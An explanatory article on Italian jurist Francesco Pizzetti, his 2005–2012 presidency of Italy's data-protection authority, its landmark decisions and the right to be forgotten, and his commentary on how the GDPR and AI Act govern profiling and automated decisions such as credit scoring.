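# Francesco Pizzetti on artificial intelligence, data protection and European regulation

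## Francesco Pizzetti and the law he writes about

Francesco Pizzetti (born 21 November 1946), who signs most of his work Franco Pizzetti, is an Italian constitutional lawyer and professor emeritus at the University of Turin. From 2005 to 2012 he was president of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, the independent public body that enforces data-protection law in Italy, known there as the Garante. He has since written and edited a series of books on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), artificial intelligence, and the EU's other rules for digital technology.

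### Career

Francesco Pizzetti graduated in law at Turin in 1970. He held a chair of constitutional law at Urbino from 1973 to 1980, and then the chair at Turin until he retired. He was also pro-rector and later vice-rector at Turin, from 1984 to 1996. The dates of his career come mainly from *CV sintetico di Francesco Maria Pizzetti*, a one-page CV dated 1 September 2019 on the site of COREP, a Turin training consortium.

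While teaching, he also worked for the state. He advised two prime ministers on constitutional affairs, Giovanni Goria in 1987–1988 and Romano Prodi in 1996–1998. He directed the national school for civil servants from 1998 to 2001 and then sat for four years on the governing council of Italy's administrative judges. None of these posts concerned data protection. He came to the subject from the law of public institutions, and his commentary on the GDPR still reflects that background, starting with the EU treaties and working down to the Italian statute.

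Parliament elected Pizzetti to the Garante's board on 16 March 2005. According to the chronicle of Forum Costituzionale (2005), an Italian constitutional-law site, the Senate chose him and Giuseppe Fortunato. The other two seats went to Mauro Paissan, already a member, and Giuseppe Chiaravalloti, the outgoing president of the Calabria region. The four made Pizzetti president on 18 April.

He succeeded Stefano Rodotà, the jurist who had led the Garante since it began work in 1997. In Garante Privacy's *Speech by the President of the italian data protection authority* (2006), his first to Parliament, Pizzetti credited Rodotà with helping to make data protection a fundamental right of European citizens, and he promised to uphold that legacy. From 2008 to 2012 he also chaired a European working group on police and justice. His term at the Garante ended in 2012, when a new board led by Antonello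 Soro took over. In 2017 he briefly returned to government as chief of staff to the minister for regional affairs.

### The Garante

Italy has a Garante because EU law requires one. Directive 95/46 of 1995, the first general European law on data protection, obliged every member state to set up a supervisory authority that acts with complete independence, and Italy did so with a 1996 law. The authority needs this independence because it supervises ministries and police databases as well as companies, and it could not do its job if a minister gave it instructions.

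The board has four members. Each house of Parliament elects two, and the four choose a president from among themselves. They serve a single seven-year term, as Progetto Winston Smith, a privacy campaign group, explains in its policy brief *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy* (2026). The single long term is meant to remove the temptation to act with re-election in mind, but the parties still control the initial election.

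The choice of Pizzetti's successors showed the difficulty. On 6 June 2012 the two houses elected Soro, Augusta Iannini, Licia Califano and Giovanna Bianchi Clerici. Parliament had collected CVs from associations and citizens beforehand, but Forum Costituzionale (2012) recorded a lively dispute in the press over whether the procedure had picked people with the right qualifications. The news site Blitz Quotidiano counted two members for the main centre-left party and two for the main centre-right party. It also pointed out that Soro was a dermatologist, although the law then required recognised experts in law or computing. Under a 2018 reform, candidates now answer a public notice and need proven experience in data protection. Parliament still chooses the members, and the 2026 brief treats the Garante's independence as an open question.

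The Garante's powers come partly from the GDPR and partly from Italian law. It can:

- demand information and documents, and carry out inspections;
- warn or reprimand an organisation, or order it to change its practice by a set date;
- order an organisation to correct or erase data;
- limit or ban a use of data altogether;
- impose fines, which for the gravest breaches reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

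Italian law makes it a crime to make false statements to the Garante and, in certain cases, to disobey its orders. It also requires the Garante to set safeguards for the use of genetic, biometric and health data. A person can complain to the Garante or go to court, but cannot pursue the same claim in both.

Pizzetti never had the power to impose the very large fines that the GDPR later introduced. His board worked mostly through prohibitions and detailed instructions. For example, Garante Privacy's *Annual Report For 2011* describes an order that a firm whose automatic dialler made silent calls must not call each affected number again for at least 30 days. Garante Privacy's *Annual Report 2005 Summary* (2006) lists 724 decisions by the board in 2005, of which 634 dealt with complaints, along with 200 inspections and 94 administrative sanctions. Pizzetti presented these figures to Parliament,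 but his board had taken office only that spring, so Rodotà's board did part of the year's work.

### The law on personal data

In *Introduzione*, the opening text of his commentary on the GDPR, Pizzetti describes data-protection law as one system with several levels. Two short provisions of EU law are at the top.

Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data. Organisations must use such data fairly, for specified purposes, and with either the person's consent or another justification provided by law. People may see the data held about them and have errors corrected. The article's last clause requires an independent authority to oversee compliance with these rules. Pizzetti emphasised that clause in 2006, when he told Parliament that data-protection bodies were the only "necessary" independent authorities in the proposed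 European constitution.

Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union repeats the right and also lets the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments make rules on the use of personal data and its free movement between countries. Everything the EU has since enacted on the subject has pursued both protection and free movement. The Lisbon Treaty made the Charter binding and brought Article 16 into effect in December 2009. Six months later, in *Discorso del Presidente*, Pizzetti (2010) called this the definitive recognition of data protection as a fundamental right, one that now applied in every field in which the Union acts.

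The GDPR, which ranks below the treaties, replaced the 1995 Directive. It was adopted in April 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. A directive tells member states what result to achieve and leaves each parliament to write its own statute, so every EU country had a different data-protection law under the 1995 Directive. The GDPR is a regulation, so the same text applies directly in every member state.

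Its rules depend on two ideas. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name is personal data, and so is a phone number, a location trail or a customer profile if someone can connect it to an individual. Information about a company as such does not count, and Italy removed companies from its own definition only in Pizzetti's last years in office. The other idea is the legal basis. Nobody may use personal data without one of six justifications:

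- the person has consented;
- a contract with the person requires it;
- a legal duty requires it;
- someone's life or other vital interests depend on it;
- a public body, or someone acting for it, needs the data for a task in the public interest;
- the organisation has a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not outweigh.

A shop can keep a customer's address to deliver a parcel without asking for consent, because the contract covers it, but it needs another legal basis to sell the address. The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, political opinions, ethnic origin and a few other sensitive matters unless a listed exception applies.

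Pizzetti returns often to several other provisions of the GDPR. Under the accountability principle, whoever decides how to use personal data must comply with the law and be able to prove it. Article 22 restricts automated decision-making, meaning decisions with legal or similarly serious effects made without meaningful human involvement. It expressly includes decisions based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead, and the national authorities settle disagreements in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

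The GDPR also leaves gaps for national law to fill, especially in the public sector, so Italy still has its own statute, the *Codice in materia di protezione dei dati personali*, or Privacy Code (Legislative Decree 196 of 30 June 2003). The government chose to amend the Code, through Decree 101 of 10 August 2018, rather than repeal it and start afresh. Pizzetti calls the result the "Codice novellato", the amended Code. Only the first part was completely rewritten. The rest mixes old and new provisions, and he warns that it contains quite a few contradictions. A separate directive and Italian decree cover police and criminal-justice data, which fall outside the GDPR.

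### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems whether or not they use personal data, and the GDPR remains in force alongside it. The Act sets duties according to risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether someone can have a loan. It requires transparency about chatbots and synthetic media, and leaves most other software alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones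 those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The part of the Act most relevant to decisions about individuals is therefore not yet in operation, and any reading of it, including Pizzetti's, is still a prediction of how it will work.

### The books

Pizzetti's CV credits him with more than 200 scholarly works, many of them on constitutional and regional law. He founded and directs a series on rights and the internet at Giappichelli, a Turin law publisher. The main books on data protection and digital regulation are these:

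- *Sette anni di protezione dati in Italia* (2012), "Seven years of data protection in Italy". Here Chiaravalloti and Pizzetti (2012), in *Sette anni di protezione dati In Italia*, with other contributors, drew up the balance of 2005–2012. It is an account by people who had been in charge.
- *Il caso del diritto all'oblio* (2013), a collection he edited on the right to be forgotten, a person's claim that old information about them be erased or made harder to find.
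- *Privacy e il diritto europeo alla protezione dei dati personali* (2016), two volumes, the first on the road from the 1995 Directive to the GDPR and the second on the GDPR itself. His CV gives the year as 2017.
- *Intelligenza artificiale, protezione dei dati personali e regolazione* (2018), a collection he edited on AI and data-protection law. It was out by 9 March 2018, when Giorio (2018), in *Privacy e intelligenza artificiale, testo a cura del prof. Pizzetti*, announced it to a mailing list, some eleven weeks before the GDPR began to apply.
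- *Protezione dei dati personali in Italia tra GDPR e codice novellato* (about 2021), a long commentary on the GDPR and the amended Privacy Code. Pizzetti wrote the five chapters of its first part, nearly 300 pages, and six other authors wrote the rest.
- *La regolazione europea della società digitale* (2024), a survey of the EU's digital laws by Pizzetti, Iannuzzi and colleagues. His own contribution is an introduction of eight pages.
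- A volume on the AI Act (2025), which carries the survey forward to the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

*La protezione dei dati personali dalla direttiva al nuovo regolamento* (Pizzetti, 2018), an article in an Italian media-law journal, looked back on the Garante's first twenty years as the GDPR arrived. Pizzetti also edited a book on search engines for Astrid, a foundation that studies public institutions.

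### What each kind of evidence can show

The official acts of 2005–2012 are evidence of what the Garante did while Pizzetti presided over it. They are weaker evidence of his own views, because the board decided by vote and he was one of its four members. Parliament's print of Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal Garante e sullo stato di attuazione del codice* (2011) names only him on the cover, but it is the institution's annual report. His speeches are better evidence of his views, though in them too he usually speaks as "we".

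His commentary is evidence of how he reads the law in force, and courts and authorities can prove him right or wrong. The contributors to the commentary on the amended Code wrote most of it between late 2019 and early 2020, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so when Pizzetti discusses artificial intelligence in that book, he is asking what the GDPR can do about it. Erik Longo and Antonio Iannuzzi wrote the sections on the AI Act in the 2024 survey, so those sections cannot count as Pizzetti's view.

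Pizzetti's policy writing shows what he wants done, but doesn't establish that anyone has done it. Some of it appears alongside his explanations of the law. In the last of his chapters on the amended Code, he moves from explaining the law to advising the board that would run the Garante from 2020 to 2027. He urges its members to be more active among their European counterparts, and proposes that the authorities jointly publish a regular overview of how data rules are keeping up with technology.

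## His record as president of the Garante, 2005–2012

Each decision of the Garante names a rapporteur, the board member who reported on the case to the others. Since the whole board voted, the rapporteur's name is the best clue to whose reasoning a decision reflects. Mauro Paissan was rapporteur for the 2007 guidelines on workplace monitoring and the 2008 Peppermint file-sharing case. Pizzetti was rapporteur for the 2008 case on Italians' tax returns. Neither these three decisions nor the 2010 one on Google's Street View cars involved a machine making a judgment about a person, so they are poor evidence of how Pizzetti would have regulated modern AI.

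### Monitoring at work

The Garante's *Guidelines Applying to the Use of E-Mails and the Internet* of 1 March 2007 followed complaints and questions about employers who monitored their staff's computers. The Workers' Statute of 1970 already prohibited equipment for watching employees from a distance, and the board applied that ban to software. Under the guidelines, an employer may not systematically record emails beyond what the email service technically needs, keep copies of the web pages each employee visits, log keystrokes, or secretly analyse a laptop. These practices are unlawful even if the employer tells employees about them. A system that serves security or maintenance, and reveals what employees do only as a side effect, can be lawful if the employer first informs and consults staff and unions.

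The board wanted employers to prevent misuse rather than investigate it afterwards. Employers could block certain websites, keep only aggregated logs, set up shared office email addresses, and let absent employees choose a colleague to check their mailbox.

The Garante later relied on the guidelines to uphold a complaint by an employee whose firm had tracked his browsing constantly and for a long time, Blitz Quotidiano reported. It was still citing them in guidance on work email more than twelve years after issuing them.

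### The Peppermint case

The German record label Peppermint and the Polish games developer Techland hired a Swiss company, Logistep, to find people sharing their songs and games on the eDonkey and GNUtella networks. Logistep's software logged each user's IP address, the file on offer and the time of the download, and could recognise a user whose IP address had changed. The two companies then asked the civil court in Rome to order Italian internet providers to name the customers behind the addresses. The court at first agreed, and the companies' lawyer sent several hundred people a letter proposing that they pay €330 to avoid a criminal complaint.

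The Garante and a consumer association joined the court proceedings, and in July 2007 the court reversed its position. Italian law let providers keep traffic data only for the investigation of crimes, so they could not hand over names in a civil case. Arena (2008), in *Monitoring the Activities of P2P Users Runs Foul of Privacy Legislation*, separates this question from whether Logistep could lawfully collect the data at all, which the Garante's board decided on 28 February 2008.

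According to Garante Privacy's *Caso Peppermint* (2008), the board banned the three companies from using the data and ordered them to erase it by 31 March 2008. It accepted that the software did not appear to intrude on anyone's computer and worked much like an ordinary file-sharing program. But people on these networks make data visible in order to exchange files, and Logistep had systematically recorded the activity of large numbers of them for another purpose, without telling them. EU law on electronic communications prohibited private parties from such monitoring. The board applied Italian law because the data had been used in Italy, where the lawyer had sent the letters, and did not decide whether that law also covered the original collection from Switzerland.

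### Tax returns online

Italian law had long let anyone consult lists of local taxpayers and their declared incomes. The lists stayed for a year in town halls and local tax offices, where people could read but not copy them. In spring 2008 the Agenzia delle Entrate, the national revenue agency, put the whole country's lists for 2005 on its website. The Garante told the agency to stop on 30 April, and the pages came down after a few hours.

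On 5 May, Agenzia delle Entrate (2008) defended publication as a guarantee of transparency and reliability. It argued that newspapers already printed people's incomes and that their articles stayed online for a long time. The board rejected this the next day. In Garante Privacy's *Taxpayers’ Lists on the Internet* (2008), with Pizzetti as rapporteur, it held that the agency's director could decide how to draw up the lists but not how the public could access them, which Parliament had already settled. Once the list was online, anyone could copy all of it, build a database from it, profile people and sell the results. Nobody could then withdraw the data at the end of the year. The agency had also failed to consult the Garante or inform taxpayers properly.

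The board banned online publication of the 2005 lists and of later years' lists in the same way. It also warned that anyone who passed on copies might be committing a crime. The Agenzia delle Entrate complied the same day, and Blitz Quotidiano later reported that the agency's director, Massimo Romano, had resigned.

Arena and Guerra (2008), in *Contribuenti fra trasparenza e privacy*, disputed the board's legal reasoning. They argued that the statute supported both readings, so the agency had done nothing unlawful, and that the real question was how much fiscal transparency Italy wanted. This is a fair objection to the board's reading of the access rules, but the agency had also failed to consult the Garante, which the Privacy Code required whatever the access rules meant.

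In a speech reported by Blitz Quotidiano, Pizzetti called Italy a backward country because it did not even know which databases it had and could not protect them. He wanted urgent technical safeguards, particularly for the police databases. The board had made a start on private databases in January 2008 by setting rules for phone and internet companies on who could keep traffic data and how to store it securely, according to Garante Privacy.

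### Street View

Google's camera cars photographed Italian streets and sent the images to a server in the United States. Several people complained that they did not want to appear online. On 15 October 2010 the board decided that Google did not need consent to take pictures in public places, but had to give people a real chance to avoid the cameras. Garante Privacy's *Excerpts From The Italian DPA’s Decision Regarding Google Streetview* (2010) lists what Google had to do within 30 days:

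- appoint a representative in Italy;
- publish each car's route on its website three days in advance;
- announce the visits in at least two newspapers and on local radio;
- mark the cars clearly.

The board could give these orders because the cars and cameras were in Italy, even though the server was not. Disobeying them carried a fine of up to €180,000, according to Garante Privacy's *Google Streetview Cars will have to be clearly marked* (2010).

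Google complied on time. In December 2013, after Pizzetti's presidency, the Garante's board under Antonello Soro fined it €1 million for the earlier, unmarked journeys, using a provision that allowed heavier penalties for large companies. Garante Privacy's *Google pays 1-million-Euro fine imposed by the Italian DPA* (2014) gives Google's 2012 turnover as over $50 billion. At the GDPR's maximum of 4%, a fine on that turnover could have reached about $2 billion.

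The cars had also picked up the content of communications on private Wi-Fi networks. The Garante ordered Google to freeze that data and sent the file to prosecutors, as it announced in *Comunicazioni “captate” su reti Wi-Fi* (2010).

Pizzetti thought that national orders of this kind were not enough. Presenting the Garante's report for 2008, he called for a new version of the World Trade Organization that would regulate telecommunications networks instead of trade, Blitz Quotidiano reported. In the Vividown case, a Milan court convicted Google executives over a video that users had uploaded. In April 2010, in SceneDigitali's *Il Garante Privacy sulla sentenza di Milano*, Pizzetti called the ruling wrong but said that new rules were now necessary and should not amount to censorship.

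### The right to be forgotten before 2014

In the same speech on the 2008 report, Pizzetti said that online newspaper archives were bringing every fact of the past back into the present. He said that these archives, combined with search engines, caused new problems that could damage people's lives.

The Garante had already faced this problem in November 2005, when its board dealt with newspaper articles that were several years old. The newspaper no longer had them on its site but, the Garante noted, Google still showed them from its own stored copies. In January 2006 the board held that a search engine's indexing is itself a use of personal data, for which the search company is responsible. Pizzetti calls this the first such decision in the EU in *Le Autorità garanti per la protezione dei dati personali*, his 2014 essay on a later EU judgment against Google. He also wrote to Google in March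 2006. But the board never penalised Google for its search results because, he explains, it doubted that the 1995 Directive gave a national authority power over servers abroad.

From about 2008 the Garante therefore turned to the newspapers, telling them to keep certain archived articles out of external search engines. A publisher can do this by adding a short instruction to the page or the site, and the article stays in the newspaper's own archive. The publisher was the practical choice because it was in Italy, it controlled the page, and a single instruction worked for all the main search engines. The Chamber of Deputies adopted the same method in 2013 for old parliamentary documents that named private citizens.

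European policy was similar. In April 2008 the EU's data-protection authorities, meeting in the group that preceded the EDPB, adopted an opinion on search engines, in which they said that a search company acting purely as an intermediary was not mainly responsible for personal data in its results. Pizzetti approved this opinion as president of the Garante, although his own board had held the opposite two years earlier. In the 2014 essay he acknowledges his part in it and suggests that the authorities had perhaps taken freedom of information too seriously.

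In judgment 5525 of 2012, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, also put the duty on the publisher, but here the duty was to update an old story with what happened next. The constitutional lawyer Tommaso Edoardo Frosini, writing in the same collection as Pizzetti, praises the judgment for its "surgical precision" because it corrects the news without deleting it.

### Google Spain

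Mario Costeja González objected that a Google search for his name still led to old notices in the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* about the seizure of his property for debt. Spain's data-protection authority ordered Google to remove the links, and Google challenged the order in court. The Spanish court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, where Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen recommended a ruling in Google's favour.

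The Corte di giustizia dell'Unione europea's *Causa C-131/12* (2014), known as Google Spain, reached the opposite conclusion on 13 May 2014. The Court held that a search company is responsible for the personal data it indexes. It also held that EU law applies if the company has a branch in a member state that sells advertising there, wherever its servers are. This removed the obstacle that had held back Pizzetti's board. A person can ask for delisting, the removal of a page from the results of a search for their name, even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. As a rule, the person's rights prevail over the company's profits and the public's interest in finding the page. The main exception is for people with a role in public life.

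Suppose a newspaper reported in 1995 that a shopkeeper had been arrested for fraud, and a court acquitted the shopkeeper in 1998. Years later, the arrest report is the first result in a search for the shopkeeper's name. Under the Garante's approach, the newspaper would block indexing, so the article would not appear in outside search engines for any query but would stay unchanged in the archive. Under the Cassation judgment, the newspaper would add the acquittal to the article, and the link could stay in Google's results. Readers would have to open the article to learn how the case ended.

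Under Google Spain, the shopkeeper would ask Google to remove the link, and the newspaper would not have to do anything. If Google agreed, the link would no longer appear in searches for the shopkeeper's name, but a search for fraud arrests in 1995 could still find the article, which would not mention the acquittal. If Google refused, the shopkeeper could turn to the Garante or a court. Google would have a better reason to refuse if the shopkeeper had since become mayor.

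### Pizzetti's argument about search engines

Pizzetti had edited *Il caso del diritto all'oblio* the year before the judgment. In the 2014 essay he refers readers to his own chapter in it, which covers both the legal and social sides of the right to be forgotten. He notes that the contributors disagreed about the Cassation judgment, particularly about how far anyone may alter a record of the past to reflect later events.

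Pizzetti reads Google Spain as a case about the ordinary right to have data erased, not the right to be forgotten. The newspaper's page stays online, so nothing has been forgotten. At most, the person gains a right not to be found easily, which he considers a description of the effect and not a separate legal right.

Pizzetti's central claim in the essay is that a search engine produces new information. The company gathers scattered pages and presents them in an order it has chosen. The resulting list gives a profile of a person that no single page gives. It also makes old facts current, because a ten-year-old article appears beside yesterday's, whereas on the newspaper's own site it keeps its date and context. Pizzetti emphasizes that the company decides how to order the results, but he does not examine how its software ranks them.

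He concludes that delisting does not threaten press freedom or historical memory, because people exercise that freedom and preserve the past on the original sites.

The argument has much in common with his board's earlier decisions. Anyone could read the tax lists in a town hall, and users of file-sharing networks could see what others offered. In both cases the board objected to what collecting the data in one place made possible. Since Pizzetti was rapporteur for the tax decision and made the point about archives in his own speech, this is probably his own view and not only the board's.

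His conclusion about the press is less convincing. If a search engine's list of results is new information, it can also be useful, and delisting takes it away from readers. Pizzetti accepts that the Court put the individual's rights above readers' interest in that information, and criticises commentators for overlooking this. But many readers find old articles only through a search engine, so they may not find a delisted article even if it stays on the newspaper's site.

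### Who decides what the public can find

Jääskinen had warned the Court against leaving search companies to weigh these interests case by case. Frosini was troubled that a private company should have a quasi-constitutional function. Di Ciommo, in *Internet e oblio*, also argued that the duty to delist conflicted with the case law of both the Court of Cassation and the European Court of Human Rights. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights had refused to order a defamatory article removed from a newspaper's website, because it was not for judges to rewrite history.

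Pizzetti answers the objection about private judges. He says that under data-protection law, a request for erasure always goes first to whoever is using the data, and the authorities get involved if that party refuses. He sees no reason to treat search engines differently, especially since the original page remains online. He is also not troubled that Google may grant requests generously to avoid claims for damages, because the Court's reasoning favours delisting anyway.

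He concedes part of the objection. The Court said very little about when the public's interest should prevail, and he calls this the judgment's main weakness. Nobody in the procedure speaks for the people who might want to find the page. He writes that the Directive did not allow for a "procuratore ai dati", a kind of public advocate who could argue the users' side against the applicant and the company. Other people named on the same page were not guaranteed a say either. For the time being, he wanted the data-protection authorities to fill the gap with detailed guidelines.

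This concession seems more important than the answer. Google decides first because that is the usual order of complaint, but only a person whose request Google has refused can appeal to the Garante. If Google wrongly grants a request, no one has an obvious reason to appeal on the public's behalf.

### The law now

Search engines are still responsible for delisting, and the Garante reviews their refusals. Alovisio's *Garante privacy sul diritto all'oblio* reports an early case from Soro's presidency in which the Garante sided with Google because the news was recent and of considerable public interest. The Garante also asked Google for the first time to correct a snippet, the short summary under a link.

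Pizzetti had been glad when the phrase "right to be forgotten" disappeared from a draft of the GDPR, but the final text includes it, in brackets, in the title of Article 17 on the right to erasure. The article makes an exception where the data are necessary for freedom of expression and information.

In September 2019 the Court of Justice held that delisting in principle requires Google to remove links only from the versions of its search engine for EU countries. Balducci (2020), in *La Corte di giustizia resetta il diritto all’oblio*, considers this limit hard to reconcile with effective protection. In December 2022 the Court added that a person can ask for delisting without first obtaining a court ruling against the publisher if they can show that the page is manifestly inaccurate.

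Italy has also legislated for people in the shopkeeper's position. Under Legislative Decree 150 of 2022, a person acquitted in court can ask for an official note on the judgment that supports a request for delisting, within the limits of Article 17.

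## His legal commentary on the GDPR and artificial intelligence

The GDPR never mentions artificial intelligence, but in early 2018 companies were about to apply the regulation to machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from examples. In the collection *Intelligenza artificiale, protezione dei dati personali e regolazione*, Pizzetti set out to establish how far the GDPR could govern these systems.

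He wrote the book's main essay, on data protection and the challenge of AI. Twelve others contributed essays, among them Giuseppe D'Acquisto on data quality and A. Massolo on civil liability. Pizzetti's tone is sometimes philosophical. *Intelligenza artificiale e dati personali* (Friso, 2022), an engineering thesis at Padua, has as its epigraph a passage in which Pizzetti calls AI perhaps humanity's fundamental dream, that of a created being who wants to become a creator.

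Roberta Angelini, a lawyer at Italy's competition authority, released her chapter in advance. In *Intelligenza artificiale e governance*, she argued that although the GDPR does not mention AI, it contains principles that seem designed for it (Angelini, 2017). She thought the most important was perhaps the protection against automated decisions, which in her view matters beyond privacy law. She also pointed out that other authorities can act when a company reuses data. In May 2017 the competition authority fined WhatsApp €3 million for leading users to believe they had to share their data with Facebook to keep using the app.

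Pizzetti gave a shorter version of his argument at a conference in Pisa in June 2018, two weeks after the GDPR began to apply. Mantelero and Poletti (2018) published it in *Regolare la tecnologia*, with a note referring readers to his book for a fuller treatment. The Pisa essay is the best short guide to his position.

### An old regulation for a new technology

Pizzetti says the GDPR was in a sense already old when it appeared. Preparatory work began in 2009, and the European Commission presented its proposal in January 2012. Cloud computing was not yet widespread then, and very large datasets still cost too much to store and process. He recalls that the 1995 Directive had the same problem. Work on it began around 1990, and by the time it appeared the commercial internet was already growing quickly.

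More specifically, Pizzetti criticises how the GDPR treats the controller, its term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The GDPR assumes a single controller who plans a use of data, assesses the risks and is responsible for the result. AI usually involves what Pizzetti calls a "catena dei trattamenti", a chain of processing. One company collects a large dataset, another uses it to develop an algorithm, a third builds the algorithm into a product, and distributors sell it. The product then collects more data about its user and anyone nearby. Each company may be a controller with its own purpose, but none is responsible for the whole chain.

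The GDPR allows for joint controllers, but Pizzetti finds this of little use because joint controllers decide together about a single operation, whereas companies in a chain decide separately.

Pizzetti thinks the GDPR is much more advanced on the rights of individuals than on the duties of controllers. A person can have data moved from one company to another, for example, and a company that corrects or erases data must normally notify everyone it passed the data to. These rights require controllers to deal with one another. He concludes that the drafters knew data passes along a chain of controllers, yet ignored this when they wrote the chapter on controllers' duties.

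He is right about the gap, but he underrates joint control. On 5 June 2018, three days before the Pisa conference, the EU Court of Justice held that an organisation running a fan page on Facebook is a joint controller with Facebook, even if it never sees the visitors' data. In July 2019 the Court said the same of the operator of a website with a Facebook "Like" button, but only for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, not for what Facebook did next. Joint control can therefore make two neighbouring companies in a chain jointly responsible, but the later stages remain as separate as Pizzetti described.

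### Where AI strains the rules

The first difficulty is that a controller must collect data for specified purposes, but machine-learning developers often discover what a dataset is good for only after analysing it. The controller may not later use the data in ways incompatible with the original purposes. Before using it for something new, the controller normally has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect people. Pizzetti thinks the problem is worst when companies share data. A firm needs a legal basis to hand over its data, and the recipient then uses it for a purpose that the first firm never set.

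The recipient needs a legal basis too. Consent is impractical when a developer has obtained millions of people's data from someone else, so developers usually rely on legitimate interest. In December 2024 the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be the legal basis for developing an AI model, provided the developer needs the data and people's interests do not outweigh the developer's. Pizzetti mentions the need for a legal basis in the Pisa essay but does not discuss which one would fit.

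Under the principle of data minimisation, a controller may use only the data it needs. But more examples usually make a better model, and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Pizzetti adds that intelligent machines need data about bystanders as well as users. A self-driving car, for instance, has to detect pedestrians who have not consented to the use of their data. In the later commentary on the amended Privacy Code, D'Acquisto returned to data quality and argued, in Pizzetti's summary, that collecting more data in more detail must not reduce its quality.

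People also have a right to know who is using their data and why. Pizzetti asks which company in a chain should tell them when the data changes hands, and what the notice should contain, but he does not answer either question.

The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into a system from the start. Before any high-risk use, they must also carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures against them. Extensive profiling that leads to serious decisions always requires one. Pizzetti observes that a company designing a system isn't yet using anyone's data, so it must plan for an indefinite group of people. He concludes that the design must include practical means for those people to exercise their rights later, a duty he thinks commentators have neglected. The company must also keep reviewing these measures once the system is running. On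 this reading, a lender that builds a scoring model it cannot explain has failed in its duty even if it hasn't yet refused anyone a loan.

### Profiling and automated decisions

Profiling and automated decision-making overlap, but the law treats them differently. An online shop that guesses from a customer's purchases that she has a baby is profiling her. The shop needs a legal basis and must tell her what it does with her data, and she can object. If the shop uses the guess only to choose which products to show her, Article 22 will not normally apply.

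The automated decisions with serious effects that Article 22 covers are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health.

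Pizzetti counts the rules on automated decisions among the GDPR's entirely new rights, at least in general data-protection law, but this exaggerates their novelty. Article 15 of the 1995 Directive already restricted fully automated decisions based on an evaluation of someone's personality, and named creditworthiness as an example. The Directive also gave people a right to know the logic involved. The GDPR added an express right to human intervention and a duty to explain the logic without being asked.

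Pizzetti is more persuasive on enforcement. He wants data-protection authorities to check whether a company's technical and organisational measures make Article 22's protection work in practice, as well as whether the company has complied on paper. He also lists the right to know the logic behind an automated decision among the rights that are hard to exercise against a chain of companies, because it may be unclear which one has to answer.

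### A refused loan

This example is invented and is not Pizzetti's. A woman applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank asks a credit bureau for a score, and the bureau's software gives her 41 out of 100. The bank's software rejects every applicant who scores below 50, so she receives a refusal within seconds, and no employee has looked at her application.

The bank has clearly made an automated decision. Whether the bureau has also made one is less clear, because it never refused her anything. The question matters because the bank may know only the score, while the bureau knows how it was calculated.

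The Court of Justice answered the question on 7 December 2023 in SCHUFA (C-634/21), which concerned Germany's main credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who took the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the bureau would not have to explain anything and the lender would be unable to. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

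Both companies therefore have duties in the hypothetical case. The bureau needs one of the three exceptions for the score itself. The woman can ask the bank to have an employee reconsider her application, and she can ask the bureau for her data, for corrections and for an explanation.

On 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. For example, the bureau could tell the loan applicant that she would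 have scored 53 if she had paid one phone bill on time. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person can see.

Having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal would change little for the bank, because under guidelines endorsed by the EDPB, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data. If the employee reads the applicant's payslips and regularly approves people who score below 50, the bank is probably no longer drawing strongly on the score, and Article 22 probably doesn't apply. The Court didn't say how often a bank must override the score to fall outside Article 22, so a bank that does so in one case out of twenty cannot be sure whether the article applies.

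SCHUFA supports Pizzetti's diagnosis. The dispute arose because one company produced the score and another used it, which is a short version of his chain. But the Court solved the problem without a code of conduct or new legislation, by interpreting Article 22, which contains one of the individual rights that he had considered the more advanced part of the GDPR.

The AI Act's postponed high-risk rules will add duties for credit scoring. Tosi (2025) expects the Act to make data-protection rights easier to exercise. The Act does not replace those rights. Lattanzi (2026), in *Protezione dei dati personali tra AI Act e Convenzione quadro del Consiglio*, points out that it expressly preserves data-protection law.

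### Codes of conduct as the remedy

Pizzetti proposes soft law as the remedy: rules that authorities or industries can write and revise without new legislation. He thinks the GDPR is flexible enough for this because he reads it as a method for handling data as well as a set of rules. In the Pisa essay, he calls codes of conduct the "strada maestra" (main road) for dealing with the chain.

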